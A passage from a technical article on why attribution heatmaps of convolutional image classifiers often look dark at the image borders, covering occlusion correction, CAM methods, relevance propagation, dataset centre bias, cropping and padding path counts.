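Dividing each pixel's sum by the number of windows that covered it removes the pattern and brings the border ratio to 1. The corrected corners are noisier than the interior, however, because a corner value depends on a single window, while an interior value is an average of 25.

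Captum averages overlapping windows in this way. MONAI, a medical imaging library, offers a soft-edged window and combines overlaps with a weighted average. Captum's windows can cause a different problem at the edge, because they start in one corner and the program cuts off the last one if it doesn't fit. With windows of 30 pixels placed side by side across 224 pixels, the eighth window is only 14 pixels wide. The strip along that edge then tends to look less important because the program hid less of it at a time. Choosing a window and step size that fit exactly avoids this. If that isn't possible, one can mirror the photograph and run the method again. If a dark strip stays on the same side of the map, it comes from the windows or the network, not the photograph.

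Methods that use random masks need the same correction. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, darken random parts of the image many times and record the class probability f for each masked image. The value of pixel λ is

S(λ) = 1 / (E[M(λ)] · N) · Σ_i f(I ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ)

Here I is the image, M_i is the i-th of N masks, with values between 0 (black) and 1 (unchanged), and ⊙ multiplies the image and mask pixel by pixel. Dividing by E[M(λ)], the average mask value at pixel λ, is the coverage correction. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, ignoring the masks' soft edges, the result is the average prediction over the masks that keep the pixel.

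Petsiuk and colleagues' masks already cover the image evenly. They start with a small grid, keep each cell with the same probability p, enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and cut out a randomly shifted piece. Every pixel, including those in the corners, therefore has an average mask value of p. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) omits the division from the formula, which only rescales the whole map if the masks are drawn this way. If each mask instead kept one 5-by-5 square at a random position inside the image, omitting the division would bring back the 25-to-1 pattern.

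The border ratio can also be misleading for these maps, because a pixel that makes no difference gets the average prediction as its value, not zero. If the average is 0.30 and pixels on the object get 0.40, an irrelevant border has three quarters of the object's value, and the border ratio is close to 1. A plot that sets the lowest value to black makes the same border look empty. Subtracting the average prediction first solves both problems.

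### Class activation maps and the walls they see through

Class activation maps are too coarse to isolate the border band. In many networks, the last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells, so each cell is 32 pixels wide when the map is stretched over a 224-pixel image. The border band is about 22 pixels wide, so it lies entirely inside the outermost cells. A cue 5 pixels from the edge and one 28 pixels from the edge fall in the same cell, and the map cannot separate them. Smooth interpolation makes the map look more detailed but adds no information.

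Measuring the original grid is more accurate. The outer ring has 24 of the 49 cells, so a map without central bias has 49% of its total there. A low share means that the outer 32 pixels are dark, which is a weaker claim than one about the border band. Each cell also responds to a part of the image much larger than 32 pixels, so even a bright outer cell may get its value from something further in.

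Grad-CAM can also misjudge the importance of positions in networks with dense layers, because it gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients over all positions, while a dense layer can weight each position differently. Suppose a feature map has one border cell and one central cell, both with the value 1, and the class score weights them by +3 and −5 respectively. The average weight is −1, so Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets both cells to zero, even though the border cell adds 3 to the score. This error cannot occur in a network where global average pooling leads directly to the class scores.

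*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* tested for the opposite error, in which a heatmap assigns importance to pixels that cannot affect the network's output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau removed the last pooling layer from a VGG-16, so that the final feature maps had 14 by 14 cells. In the first dense layer, they fixed all weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero, and then trained the network on ImageNet. Cells in the remaining rows also draw on pixels further down, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% without the zeroed weights.

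They then made two sets of 100 test images, with one image per animal class in each set. For the first set, they joined the upper 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another of the same class. For the second, they used an image generator to draw one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind. Each image therefore had one animal in the visible part and another in the hidden strip. The score is the square root of the sum of squared values in the strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole map, times 100. A correct map scores 0, and a uniform map would score 49.

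| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Grad-CAM gave the hidden strip less importance than a uniform map would, but clearly more than zero. Eigen-CAM did no better than the uniform map. The images were made to have an animal in the strip, so the scores for ordinary photographs may differ. The problem doesn't depend on how the network was trained, though. For a small network with random weights and a similar wall, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* proves that Grad-CAM's expected score is positive in the hidden part wherever the image isn't black, provided there are more than 20 filters.

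HiResCAM avoids the error by multiplying each cell by its own gradient instead of the average. The gradient is zero in the nine blocked rows, so the map is zero there too. But this can make the map too dark. The blocked rows correspond to the bottom 144 pixel rows of the image, of which only 54 were unable to affect the output. The other 90 could affect it through cells higher up, and HiResCAM leaves most of that area black as well. For a network with dense layers, comparing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM shows whether the averaged weights matter, but neither map shows exactly which pixels can affect the output.

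### Relevance that never reaches the pixels

Under the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, the zeros in the padding contribute nothing, so they take no relevance away from the image. For example, when a 3-by-3 filter is centered on a corner pixel, five of its nine inputs are padding, and the four real pixels share all the relevance passed back through the filter.

The same rule gives no relevance to a real pixel whose value is zero. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) calls this an obvious sign of bias and points to special rules for the first layer, but those rules can create their own edge effect. If a rule divided relevance equally among all nine inputs regardless of their values, the padding would receive five ninths of the relevance at a corner and one third along an edge. That relevance would be lost when the program cuts the padding off.

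The bias terms can absorb relevance too. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes how the method includes the bias in the sum that normalises the shares but doesn't pass the bias's share on to any pixel. Suppose each real input of a 3-by-3 filter contributes 0.5 and the bias is 1.5. In the interior, the nine inputs contribute 4.5 of a total of 6, so they receive 75% of the relevance. At the corner, only four inputs are real, and they contribute 2 of 3.5, so they receive 57%. If relevance stayed near the corner through three such layers, 19% would reach the pixels, compared with 42% in the interior.

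A negative bias instead brightens the corner relative to the interior. With a bias of −0.5, the inputs receive 112% of the relevance in the interior and 133% at the corner. Whether biases darken the border therefore depends on the network.

Large empty areas are an extreme case. *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Network Protein-Ligand Scoring* (2018) found that empty space in the input produced "dead" units in the first layer, with an activation of zero. The basic rule then divides by zero. Adding a small constant to the denominator is the usual remedy, but it loses some of the relevance. A wide black frame around a photograph can cause the same problem.

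One can check for these losses by adding up the relevance in each layer and comparing the total with the class score. If the relevance of the pixels adds up to only 60% of the score, the other 40% was lost between the output and the pixels, and comparing the layers position by position shows whether more of it was lost near the edge. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) notes that an exact match requires keeping the bias terms out, for instance by training a network with all of them set to zero. But that would be a different network, so its heatmaps may not describe the original one.

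### When agreement between methods counts

*Saliency Maps* recommends validating a heatmap with several methods. Their agreement is stronger evidence when they work differently. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros equals gradient times input for networks whose output doubles when every input value doubles. In these networks, which include ReLU networks without biases, the gradient is the same all the way from the baseline to the image, so averaging it changes nothing. Basic relevance propagation also reduces to gradient times input under the conditions that Shrikumar and colleagues gave, so matching maps from these three methods may come from the same calculation.

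Methods that are not equivalent can also share a limitation. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that gradient times input and relevance propagation implicitly use zero as their baseline. Random masks that darken the image and occlusion with a black square compare the image with black. If black is zero in the network's input, all of these methods will rate a black frame as unimportant, because none of them changes it.

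Other similarities come from the image. LIME and KernelSHAP divide a photograph into patches of similar colour and score each patch. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that the outlines in their maps stayed very similar (a correlation of about 0.86 on two networks) after random weights replaced the original ones, although the ranking of the pixels changed a lot. Two such maps can look alike because they have the same patches.

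A more convincing test of a dark border combines integrated gradients, using both a black and a white baseline, with occlusion, using a grey or blurred window and the coverage correction. The first method follows gradients and the second changes the image, so they share few errors. If both give a low border ratio, the method is unlikely to be the cause. If they disagree, the border needs further testing before either map can support a conclusion.

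This kind of agreement makes the network a more likely source of the dark border than the attribution method, but it doesn't show whether the network learned to ignore the border or does so because of its architecture. All the methods are applied to the same network, so they can all show a pattern that comes from the architecture, such as the central bias of the untrained networks in *When Random Saliency Looks Trained*.

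## Checking where the informative pixels lie in the training images

If the attribution method is not the cause, the dark border may come from the photographs. When objects rarely reach the edge of the picture, heatmaps that correctly mark the objects have a dark border on average, and there is no need to look for a cause in the network. Checking this requires a second map of how often an object covers each position.

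### Building an object-position map

The map requires bounding boxes or masks (exact outlines) for the same images as the heatmaps. It takes four steps:

1. Apply the network's resizing and cropping to each box or mask, and cut off whatever falls outside the input.
2. For each image, set the pixels on the object to 1 and all others to 0.
3. Divide each of these maps by its sum and average them over all images.
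4. Reduce this map and the average heatmap to a coarse grid, such as 14 by 14 cells, and compute the correlation between them.

The third step gives the average heatmap of a hypothetical method that spreads all attribution evenly over the object. The border ratio of this heatmap can therefore be compared directly with that of the real heatmaps.

The first step can change an object's position considerably. Suppose a photograph measures 500 by 375 pixels, and the program shrinks its shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. An object that spans 10% to 40% of the photograph's width then spans 0% to 35% of the input's width. It touches the edge of the input, although it was 50 pixels from the edge of the photograph.

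Masks are better than boxes for thin or irregular objects, because a box also contains background. A map of the objects' centre points is less suitable for this comparison, because it leaves out the pixels near the edge that a large object in the middle covers.

ImageNet has boxes for all validation images but only some training images. *Corner Cases* compared the validation boxes with those from Grounding DINO, a detection model. The overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) averaged 0.87 overall but less than 0.8 in 139 of the 1,000 classes. Grounding DINO's boxes are accurate enough for averaging over the whole dataset, but before mapping a single class, it is worth looking at some of its boxes.

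### How strongly photographs favour the middle

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, marked the eyes of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers by hand. They plotted the eyes' positions and the distance between them, which indicates how large the dog appears. Almost all the photographs were centred close-ups of the face.

Dogs' faces are natural subjects for close-ups, so this class may be unusual. Azulay and Weiss therefore also ran chi-squared tests for all ImageNet categories and concluded that the dataset is extremely biased in the sizes and positions of its objects. The test compares the number of objects in each range of sizes or positions with the number expected from an even spread. With enough images, it can rule out an even spread even when the preference is mild, so it is a poor measure of how strong the bias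 is.

Szabó and Horváth mapped how often the centre of an object falls at each position in COCO images, and how often a bounding box covers each position. Both maps are bright in the middle, and objects seldom appear around the edges. The bias seems weaker than in PASCAL VOC, since pointing at the middle of the image scored much lower on COCO in the pointing game. Part of that difference may be because COCO's objects are smaller and so harder to hit.

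*On the Distribution of Salient Objects in Web Images* (Schauerte and Stiefelhagen, 2015) gives more precise numbers for 1,000 web photographs with an outlined main object. With coordinates from 0 to 1, the average object centre was at (0.502, 0.502), with a standard deviation of about 0.15 in each direction. The distances from the middle fitted a Gaussian curve, and no direction was more common than another. If we extend this curve over the whole image, about 1.4% of the object centres would lie in the border band, which covers 36% of the area. However, the photographs come from a collection of more than 60,000, from which the collectors kept only images with a distinct main object, so objects in photographs in general are probably less centred.

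A newer paper, *Corner Cases*, measures where objects lie in ImageNet images. The centres of the objects' bounding boxes cluster around the middle of the image, with some along the horizontal and vertical axes and very few in the corners. The paper also gives each class a centre score, which is 1 minus the distance between the object's centre and the image's centre, averaged over the class's objects. The distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets. Most classes score high, and the average object's box fills about half the image.

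The boxes are central partly because they are large. A square box that covers half of a square image has sides 0.71 times as long as the image's, so its centre cannot be more than 0.15 from the middle horizontally or vertically, on coordinates from 0 to 1. If we placed such boxes at random, the centre score would still average 0.90 on these coordinates, compared with 0.67 for random points.

The position map for these randomly placed boxes would have a border ratio of 0.26, almost the same as the 0.25 of the invented heatmaps used earlier to illustrate a strong central bias. Even boxes with sides a fifth as long as the image's would give 0.34. A dark border can therefore come largely from how much of the frame the subject fills, even if the photographer didn't center it.

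The evidence for a class also sometimes lies outside the object. *Corner Cases* removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps with generated background and gave the results to a classifier. Accuracy tended to be higher for classes with small, off-centre objects, although the correlation was weak. "Volleyball" has the lowest centre score of all classes and was among those the classifier recognised best without the object. For a class like this, as for the ducks on water, a correct heatmap may not match the object-position map.

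### What a dense network learns about pixels that never change

Object positions can also affect a network's weights during training. The clearest case is a dense network, which has a separate weight for every pixel, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. According to *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges scaled each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box and placed its centre of mass in the middle of a 28-by-28 image.

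Most images therefore have a wide black margin, but its shape varies. According to *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019), only 65 of the 784 pixels are zero in all 70,000 images. The outermost ring has 108 pixels, so some digits reach the edge.

A unit k in the first layer of a dense network computes

z_k = Σ_i w_ki x_i + b_k,

where x_i is the value of pixel i, w_ki is its weight and b_k is the bias. During training, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the weight is

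∂L/∂w_ki = δ_k x_i, with δ_k = ∂L/∂z_k.

If x_i is zero in every image, this gradient is zero at every step, and the weight keeps its random initial value. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) shows this for linear regression. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) uses the same argument for networks with one hidden layer.

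Many training programs also apply weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With a learning rate η and a penalty strength λ, each step multiplies the unused weights by 1 − ηλ. After T steps,

w_ki(T) = (1 − ηλ)^T · w_ki(0).

*Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) derives the same kind of shrinkage for deeper networks without ReLUs. The shrinkage can be slow. If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.0005, the weights still have 61% of their initial size after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000.

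The effect on the heatmap depends on the method. The gradient at pixel i is Σ_k (∂S/∂z_k) w_ki, where S is the class score. For an always-black pixel, this sum mixes weights left over from random initialization, so the gradient map shows speckle unrelated to the digits. Gradient times input multiplies this gradient by x_i = 0, so its map has a black border.

The network can remain sensitive to the pixels in the black border. Melamed and colleagues prove that, without weight decay, the gradient over the constant inputs has a length of at least √(kℓ / 2md) with high probability, where k of the m hidden units are active and ℓ of the d inputs are constant. If there are enough constant inputs relative to the number of hidden units, a small change to them can flip the classification. The speckle in the gradient map correctly shows how the network would respond to ink at the border, but this response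 results from the chance values of the initial weights.

Pixels that vary only slightly have a similar problem. In He and colleagues' linear regression, the fitted weight of an uninformative input with standard deviation σ is on the order of 1/(σ√N) after training on N examples. With σ = 0.01, bringing this weight down to 1 takes about 10,000 examples. Gradient descent also takes longer to fit a pixel's weight when the pixel varies less, so these weights can stay close to their initial values for a long time.

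Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, compared the two kinds of map on MNIST, using a dense network with 200 hidden units. The gradient was non-zero over the entire image. The map from the basic relevance propagation rule, which equals gradient times input for this network, was almost entirely confined to the digit. It became less clear when they added noise to the images, because its sharpness had come partly from the black pixels being exactly zero. They argue that a focus on the centre is reasonable for MNIST because the images differ there.

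In practice, black is often not zero, because many programs subtract the mean pixel value and divide by the standard deviation. For the MNIST training set, these are 0.1307 and 0.3081, according to the PyTorch forum thread *In the Examples, why they are using transforms.Normalize((0.1307,), (0.3081,)*. Black then becomes (0 − 0.1307) / 0.3081 ≈ −0.42.

The weights of the always-black pixels now all receive the same gradient, −0.42 δ_k, so they move up or down together. Without weight decay, the differences between them stay exactly as they were before training. Together, these pixels add the constant −0.42 Σ_i w_ki to z_k in every image, so they act as a shared bias term. With 65 such pixels, a training step changes the sum of this constant and b_k about 12.7 times as much as it changes b_k alone (1 + 65 × 0.42²).

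Gradient times input is no longer zero at these pixels, so the border may appear important even though it is identical in every image. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) demonstrate this dependence on the encoding in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They shifted the MNIST pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 and adjusted the first layer's biases to keep the network's outputs the same. The gradient maps didn't change, but the maps from gradient times input did. Integrated gradients gave the same map with a black baseline but a different one with a baseline of zeros.

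Before interpreting the border of a pixel-attribution heatmap, one should check which pixel value represents black and compute each pixel's standard deviation over the training set. If a pixel's standard deviation is zero, a dense network cannot have learned anything specific to that pixel from the training images, whether the heatmap is bright or dark there.

### Why this does not carry over directly to convolutions

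A convolutional layer has no separate weights for border pixels. It applies the same filter at every position p, so the gradient for a filter weight w_j is a sum over the whole image:

∂L/∂w_j = Σ_p δ_p x_(p+j).

A border that is always black adds nothing to this sum, but the rest of the image still trains the weight, and the network applies the trained filter at the border too. A filter that responds to a dog's eye in the middle of the image also responds to the same eye near the edge, as long as the eye and its surroundings fit inside the frame.

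In the ideal case, global average pooling removes all information about an object's position. Azulay and Weiss point out that when an object moves, the feature map of a purely convolutional network moves with it, so the sum over all positions stays the same. This requires a stride of one in every layer. With a stride of two, a filter that responds only when a feature is exactly at its centre would detect the feature at even pixel positions and miss it at odd ones.

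Azulay and Weiss put the combined stride of InceptionResNetV2 at 60 pixels, so the network is exactly invariant to only one in 3,600 shifts. But this sensitivity to shifts depends on where the object falls on the grid of filter positions, not on its distance from the edge. It should mostly cancel out in an average over many images, so it is an unlikely cause of a dark border.

In a convolutional network with global average pooling, the heatmap's border is therefore dark mainly because the object is absent there, unless something else in the network provides information about position. Zero padding can do this, and so can dense layers after the last convolution, since they weight each cell of the final feature maps separately. After a ReLU, a feature map that responds to dogs' faces can be exactly zero wherever there is no face. If no training image has a face in a corner cell, the dense weight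 for that cell gets no gradient from the data, and the MNIST argument about pixels also applies to cells.

The training images could also have a less direct influence. Azulay and Weiss argue that a network can reach zero training error by handling only the object positions and sizes that occur in training. The loss does not reward it for handling objects elsewhere.

### What cropping does to the border

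Most image classifiers train on random crops of photographs, resized to the input size. The training program takes a new crop each time it uses a photograph, and pixels near the edge are less likely to be included than pixels near the centre.

Take a crop half as long as a row of pixels, with its left end equally likely to be anywhere in the first half of the row. A pixel 5% from the left edge is included only if the crop starts in the first 5% of the row, which happens 0.05 / 0.5 = 10% of the time. The middle is always included. If the vertical position is random in the same way, a pixel 5% from both edges appears in 10% × 10% = 1% of the crops. Longer crops reduce the difference:

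| Crop length, as a share of the side | Pixel 5% from one edge, midway along it | Pixel 5% from two edges | Middle pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 100% |
| 71% | 17% | 3% | 100% |
| 87.5% | 40% | 16% | 100% |

A watermark in the corner of a photograph therefore has little influence on training if the crops are small. But these percentages describe positions in the photograph, not in the network's input. The crop always fills the input, so the input's edge pixels contain image content at every training step.

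Random crops also move objects towards the edge of the network's input. If a crop covers half the photograph's width and starts at a fraction a of that width, the middle of the photograph appears at (0.5 − a) / 0.5 of the crop's width. Since a is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the middle of the photograph is equally likely to appear anywhere across the input. If the crop covers 87.5% of the photograph's width, the middle stays between 43% and 57% of the crop's width.

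Random crops can place plenty of content at the edges of training images even when the original photographs are perfectly centred. However, this content is often only part of an enlarged object, so small, complete objects may still be rare near the edges. To measure where objects appeared during training, one can draw random crops with the training settings and apply them to the bounding boxes. This gives a separate position map for training, which may be much flatter than the one for the test images.

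At test time, the usual centre crop from 256 to 224 pixels removes 1 − (224/256)² = 23% of a square photograph before any heatmap is drawn. The discarded pixels all come from the border band, which loses about two thirds of its pixels. A 3:2 photograph loses 49%.

Preprocessing for other networks discards different amounts. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP models, which match images with text. They shrank the shorter side of each image directly to 224 pixels before the centre crop, which removes nothing from a square photograph and a third of a 3:2 photograph. They were comparing central with off-centre objects, so they checked that the objects were still visible in every real photograph after cropping.

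*Corner Cases* notes that the centre crop works well because of photographer's bias. It cites an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues, who enlarged images from two difficult test sets and cropped them at many positions. The centre crop gave the highest accuracy. High test accuracy after centre cropping therefore doesn't show that a network can handle objects near the edge of a photograph.

### What a match between the two maps supports

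If the average heatmap resembles the object-position map, the dark border is about what we would expect from heatmaps that follow the objects. Photographer's bias is then enough to explain the border, although there may be other causes.

A high correlation between the maps is weak evidence even for this, because any two maps with a bright centre correlate strongly. Two Gaussians at the centre of a square image, one with a standard deviation of 20% of the width and the other with 30%, have a correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of exactly 1. As with localisation scores, the centre-only map's result on the same images is the baseline to exceed.

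Differences between classes are more informative than the central pattern they share. To isolate these differences, one can subtract the average heatmap over all classes from each class's heatmap, do the same with the position maps, and then correlate what remains. If objects of one class tend to be low in the picture and the heatmaps for that class are also brighter there, the heatmaps probably follow the objects.

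If the border ratio is 0.5 in the position map but 0.1 in the heatmaps, the position of the objects doesn't fully explain the dark border. The difference could still be harmless, since a classifier may rely on an animal's face even when its legs and tail extend to the edge.

None of these comparisons can show that the network learned a preference for the centre. Heatmaps could favour the centre because the network uses objects wherever they are and they are often in the middle, or because it gives the middle extra weight. Chew and colleagues describe a similar distinction from research on human gaze, where people look at the middle of pictures partly because photographers put interesting things there and partly because they habitually look there first.

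Both networks can produce nearly the same average heatmap. Suppose the object lies in the interior in 95 of 100 images and in the border band in the other five. Network A always uses the object, so 80% of its attribution falls on the object and the rest is spread evenly over the image. Network B does the same for objects in the interior but does not respond to objects in the border band, so its attribution for those five images is spread evenly.

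| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Border ratio over all 100 images | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Share of attribution in the border band, five images with the object there | 87% | 36% |

Both border ratios are low, and both average maps would correlate strongly with the object-position map. The networks differ clearly only on the five images with an object at the border. The centre-focused heatmaps of an untrained network can also match the position map, and that match cannot come from learning.

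Averaging the heatmaps separately for images with an object in the border band can help explain the low importance of the borders. If the border receives high importance in these images, the network probably has no strong preference for the centre. If its importance remains low, the reason is harder to determine, because photographs with an object at the edge also differ in other ways. The object may be smaller or partly cut off, or something else may occupy the middle. Separating the effect of position from these differences requires placing the same object at different positions.

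## Counting the routes from each pixel to the output

A convolutional network could give edge pixels less influence even if objects were spread evenly over the training photographs, because fewer routes lead from those pixels to the final feature map. The number of routes, called the path count, depends only on the filter sizes, strides and padding, so we can calculate it without any images or trained weights.

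In a layer with a 3-by-3 filter that moves one pixel at a time, the filter covers an interior pixel at nine positions, once with each of its nine cells. It covers a corner pixel at only one position without padding, and at four with zero padding.

Further layers are easier to follow in a single row of pixels with a filter three pixels wide. Each pixel passes its value to its own position and to the two next to it. For an edge pixel, one of these three positions lies outside the row. The next layer puts a zero there, so that route ends. After one layer, each edge pixel has 2 routes and every other pixel has 3.

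To add a layer, we add up the counts of all positions to which a pixel passes its value. For two layers, the edge pixel has 2 + 3 = 5 routes and its neighbour has 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. For three layers, the edge pixel has 5 + 8 = 13. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical counts multiply:

| Zero-padded layers | Row: edge | Row: interior | Image: corner | Image: interior | Corner's share of the interior count |
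|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 44% |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 25 | 81 | 31% |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 169 | 729 | 23% |
| 10 | 17,303 | 59,049 | 299 million | 3.5 billion | 9% |

*Mind the Pad* points out that the differences in route counts between pixels grow exponentially with the number of layers. In the table, the gap between the corner and the interior grows from 5 to 56 to 560. But a heatmap shows relative values, and the ratio of the corner's count to the interior's falls much more slowly. In a deep stack, doubling the number of layers only about halves that ratio.

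Without padding, the ratio of corner routes to interior routes falls sharply as layers are added, because a corner pixel always has exactly one route, while an interior pixel has 81 after two layers and 729 after three.

### How far the loss reaches into the image

Every layer widens the zone in which pixels have fewer routes than the maximum. Alsallakh, Miglani and colleagues, in *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?*, give a formula for its width E, in input pixels:

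E = Σ_i (d_i k_i − p_i − s_i − d_i + 1) · Π_(j<i) s_j

For layer i, k_i is the filter width, p_i is the padding on each side, and s_i is the stride. The dilation d_i is the spacing between the filter's cells, which is 1 for an ordinary filter. Multiplying by the product of the earlier strides converts the layer's own pixels into input pixels. A 3-by-3 layer with a stride of 1 adds 1 pixel at its own resolution if it is zero-padded and 2 if it has no padding.

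ResNet-50 shrinks the image by a factor of 4 before the first of its four blocks, and by another factor of 2 between blocks. The blocks contain 3, 3, 5 and 2 of these 3-by-3 layers, so

E = 4·3 + 8·3 + 16·5 + 32·2 = 180.

The last two blocks contribute 144 of the 180 pixels, because each cell in them spans 16 or 32 input pixels. The calculation leaves out the 7-by-7 filter in the first layer, which would add 2 pixels by the same formula.

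A pixel has the full count of routes only if it is at least E = 180 pixels from every edge, which requires an image more than 360 pixels wide. The standard input is 224 pixels wide, so none of its pixels has the full count. ResNet-101 has 17 more layers in its third block than ResNet-50, which raises E to 452.

These widths can exaggerate the effect, since a pixel well inside the zone may lack only a few routes. VGG-16 is simple enough for a rough calculation because it has no shortcuts between layers. Its E is 90, so only the central 44 by 44 pixels have the full count. A pixel in the middle of an edge has about 7% of the full count and a corner pixel about 0.5%, but a pixel 22 pixels in from the middle of an edge already has about 72%. The border ratio of the whole map of path counts is about 0.55, which shows a clear central bias, though a weaker one than in the invented heatmaps used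 earlier, where the ratio was 0.25.

Anyone can compute such a map for their own network. *Mind the Pad* sets all weights to 1 and takes the gradient of the final convolutional layer's summed output. It is safer to divide each filter's weights by their number, which prevents overflow and only rescales the map. One should also set the biases to zero, switch off the normalisation layers and replace max pooling with average pooling.

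### The effective receptive field of one unit

Another well-known result seems to predict a much stronger central bias. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how much each pixel influences a single unit of a later layer, using the derivative of the unit's value with respect to the pixel. The pixels with a non-negligible influence make up the unit's effective receptive field.

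With all weights set to one, the derivative is again a number of routes. After three layers in a row of pixels, a unit depends on seven pixels, which have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to it. These numbers are the coefficients of (1 + z + z²)³. For n layers with filters of width k, they are the coefficients of

(1 + z + … + z^(k−1))^n,

which approach a Gaussian curve as n grows, for the same reason that the total of many dice does. The standard deviation is

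σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12).

For filters three pixels wide, σ is 2 pixels after 6 layers, 4 after 24 and 8 after 96. The full range of pixels that can reach the unit is 13, 49 and 193 pixels wide at those depths. The spread grows only with the square root of the depth, so it takes up a smaller part of the range as the depth increases.

Luo and colleagues confirmed this in artificial networks, where the field's size grew as depth to the power of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. They also found that training widens the field. In a segmentation network with a range of 505 pixels, the field's diameter grew from about 100 to almost 150 pixels during training.

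The square-root rule does not hold across trained ResNets of different depths. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, fitted Gaussians to the central unit's field in nine ImageNet-trained networks of this family. The standard deviations ranged from 57 to 97 pixels. ResNet-152 has about three times as many layers as ResNet-50, but its field was slightly narrower (about 60 pixels against 63).

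A likely reason is that ResNets have shortcuts around their blocks, so many routes pass through only a few convolutions. Downsampling has a clearer effect. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) found that the receptive fields in ResNet-50, measured on 5,000 COCO images, widened from one stage to the next by roughly the stride between them.

### Why the fields add up to a flatter map

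In a picture of such a field, the bright spot is in the middle of the dark square because the researchers chose the central unit. A unit near the left edge of the final map has its field near the left edge of the image. The picture therefore doesn't prove that the network concentrates on the middle of the image, though Luo and colleagues encourage this reading a little when they suggest that convolutional networks may form a "foveal representation", named after the part of the retina with the sharpest vision.

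With global average pooling, all units count equally. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, writes the class scores as

z = (1/N) Σ_i (Θᵀh_i + b),

where h_i holds the feature values at position i of the final map, N is the number of positions, and Θ and b are the weights and biases of the last layer. The score for the image is thus the plain average of the scores at all positions. Its gradient is the average of their gradients, so the heatmap combines the fields of all positions and not only the central one.

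In the three-layer example, an interior pixel has 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to the seven units around it, and the total is 27 for every interior pixel. For the edge pixel, 10 of these 27 routes would end outside the row. Another 4 would leave the row and come back, but the padding zeros interrupt them. The remaining 13 are the edge pixel's path count in the table above. The overlapping Gaussians add up to the same count throughout the interior, and the count drops only near the boundary.

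The size of the flat area depends on how wide the fields are compared with the image. Suppose every field in ResNet-50 is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 63 pixels, cut off at the edges of a 224-pixel image. Compared with the pixel in the middle of the image, pixels at the edge then have this much influence:

| | Middle of an edge | Corner | Border ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the central unit | 21% | 4% | 0.46 |
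| On the average of all units | 54% | 29% | 0.76 |

The receptive fields here are so wide that influence still declines gently from the middle outwards. Even so, judging the network by its central unit would greatly exaggerate the central bias.

In *Top-GAP*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) compared the central and corner units of trained networks by averaging the absolute gradient of each over all input pixels. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the centre's value minus the corner's ranged from −0.034 to 0.273. The averages were 0.412 for the centre and 0.343 for the corner, so the corner units were almost as sensitive to the image as the central ones.

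Nieradzik and colleagues' own method averages only the highest values of a finer final map and penalises activity elsewhere, which raised the difference to between 0.242 and 0.529. They conclude that in standard networks the centre of the image has the same effect as the corner. Their measurement does not quite show this, because it compares units of the final map and adds up the influence of all pixels on each unit. A corner unit could get much of its sensitivity from pixels nearer the centre.

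### When a centre-heavy field does matter

The receptive field of the central unit describes the whole network better if the output depends mainly on the central cells of the final map. This can happen in a network with dense layers, or with pooling that keeps only the highest values if these are usually in the middle.

Even with global average pooling, a gradient map can have a dark border because of where the object is in the photograph. A ReLU passes no gradient where its output is zero, so if a centred dog activates only the central cells, the map consists mostly of those cells' receptive fields. If the dog were near the edge, the active cells and their receptive fields would be near the edge too.

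Averaging over all positions also dilutes the evidence from small objects, wherever they are. Karjauv applied the last layer of a ResNet-50 separately at each position for the photographs of ImageNet-A, a test set designed to be difficult. The network classified only 7.2% of the photographs correctly, but the correct class ranked first in at least one position in 38.9% of them. Requiring only one correct position is lenient, but the gap is large. A failure to classify a small object near the edge is therefore not enough to show that its position caused the failure.

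### Other kinds of padding

The usual alternatives to zeros fill the frame with values from the image or feature map itself. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, describe the common ones. For a single layer with a 3-by-3 filter, they give these path counts:

| Padding | What fills the frame | Corner | Middle of an edge | Interior |
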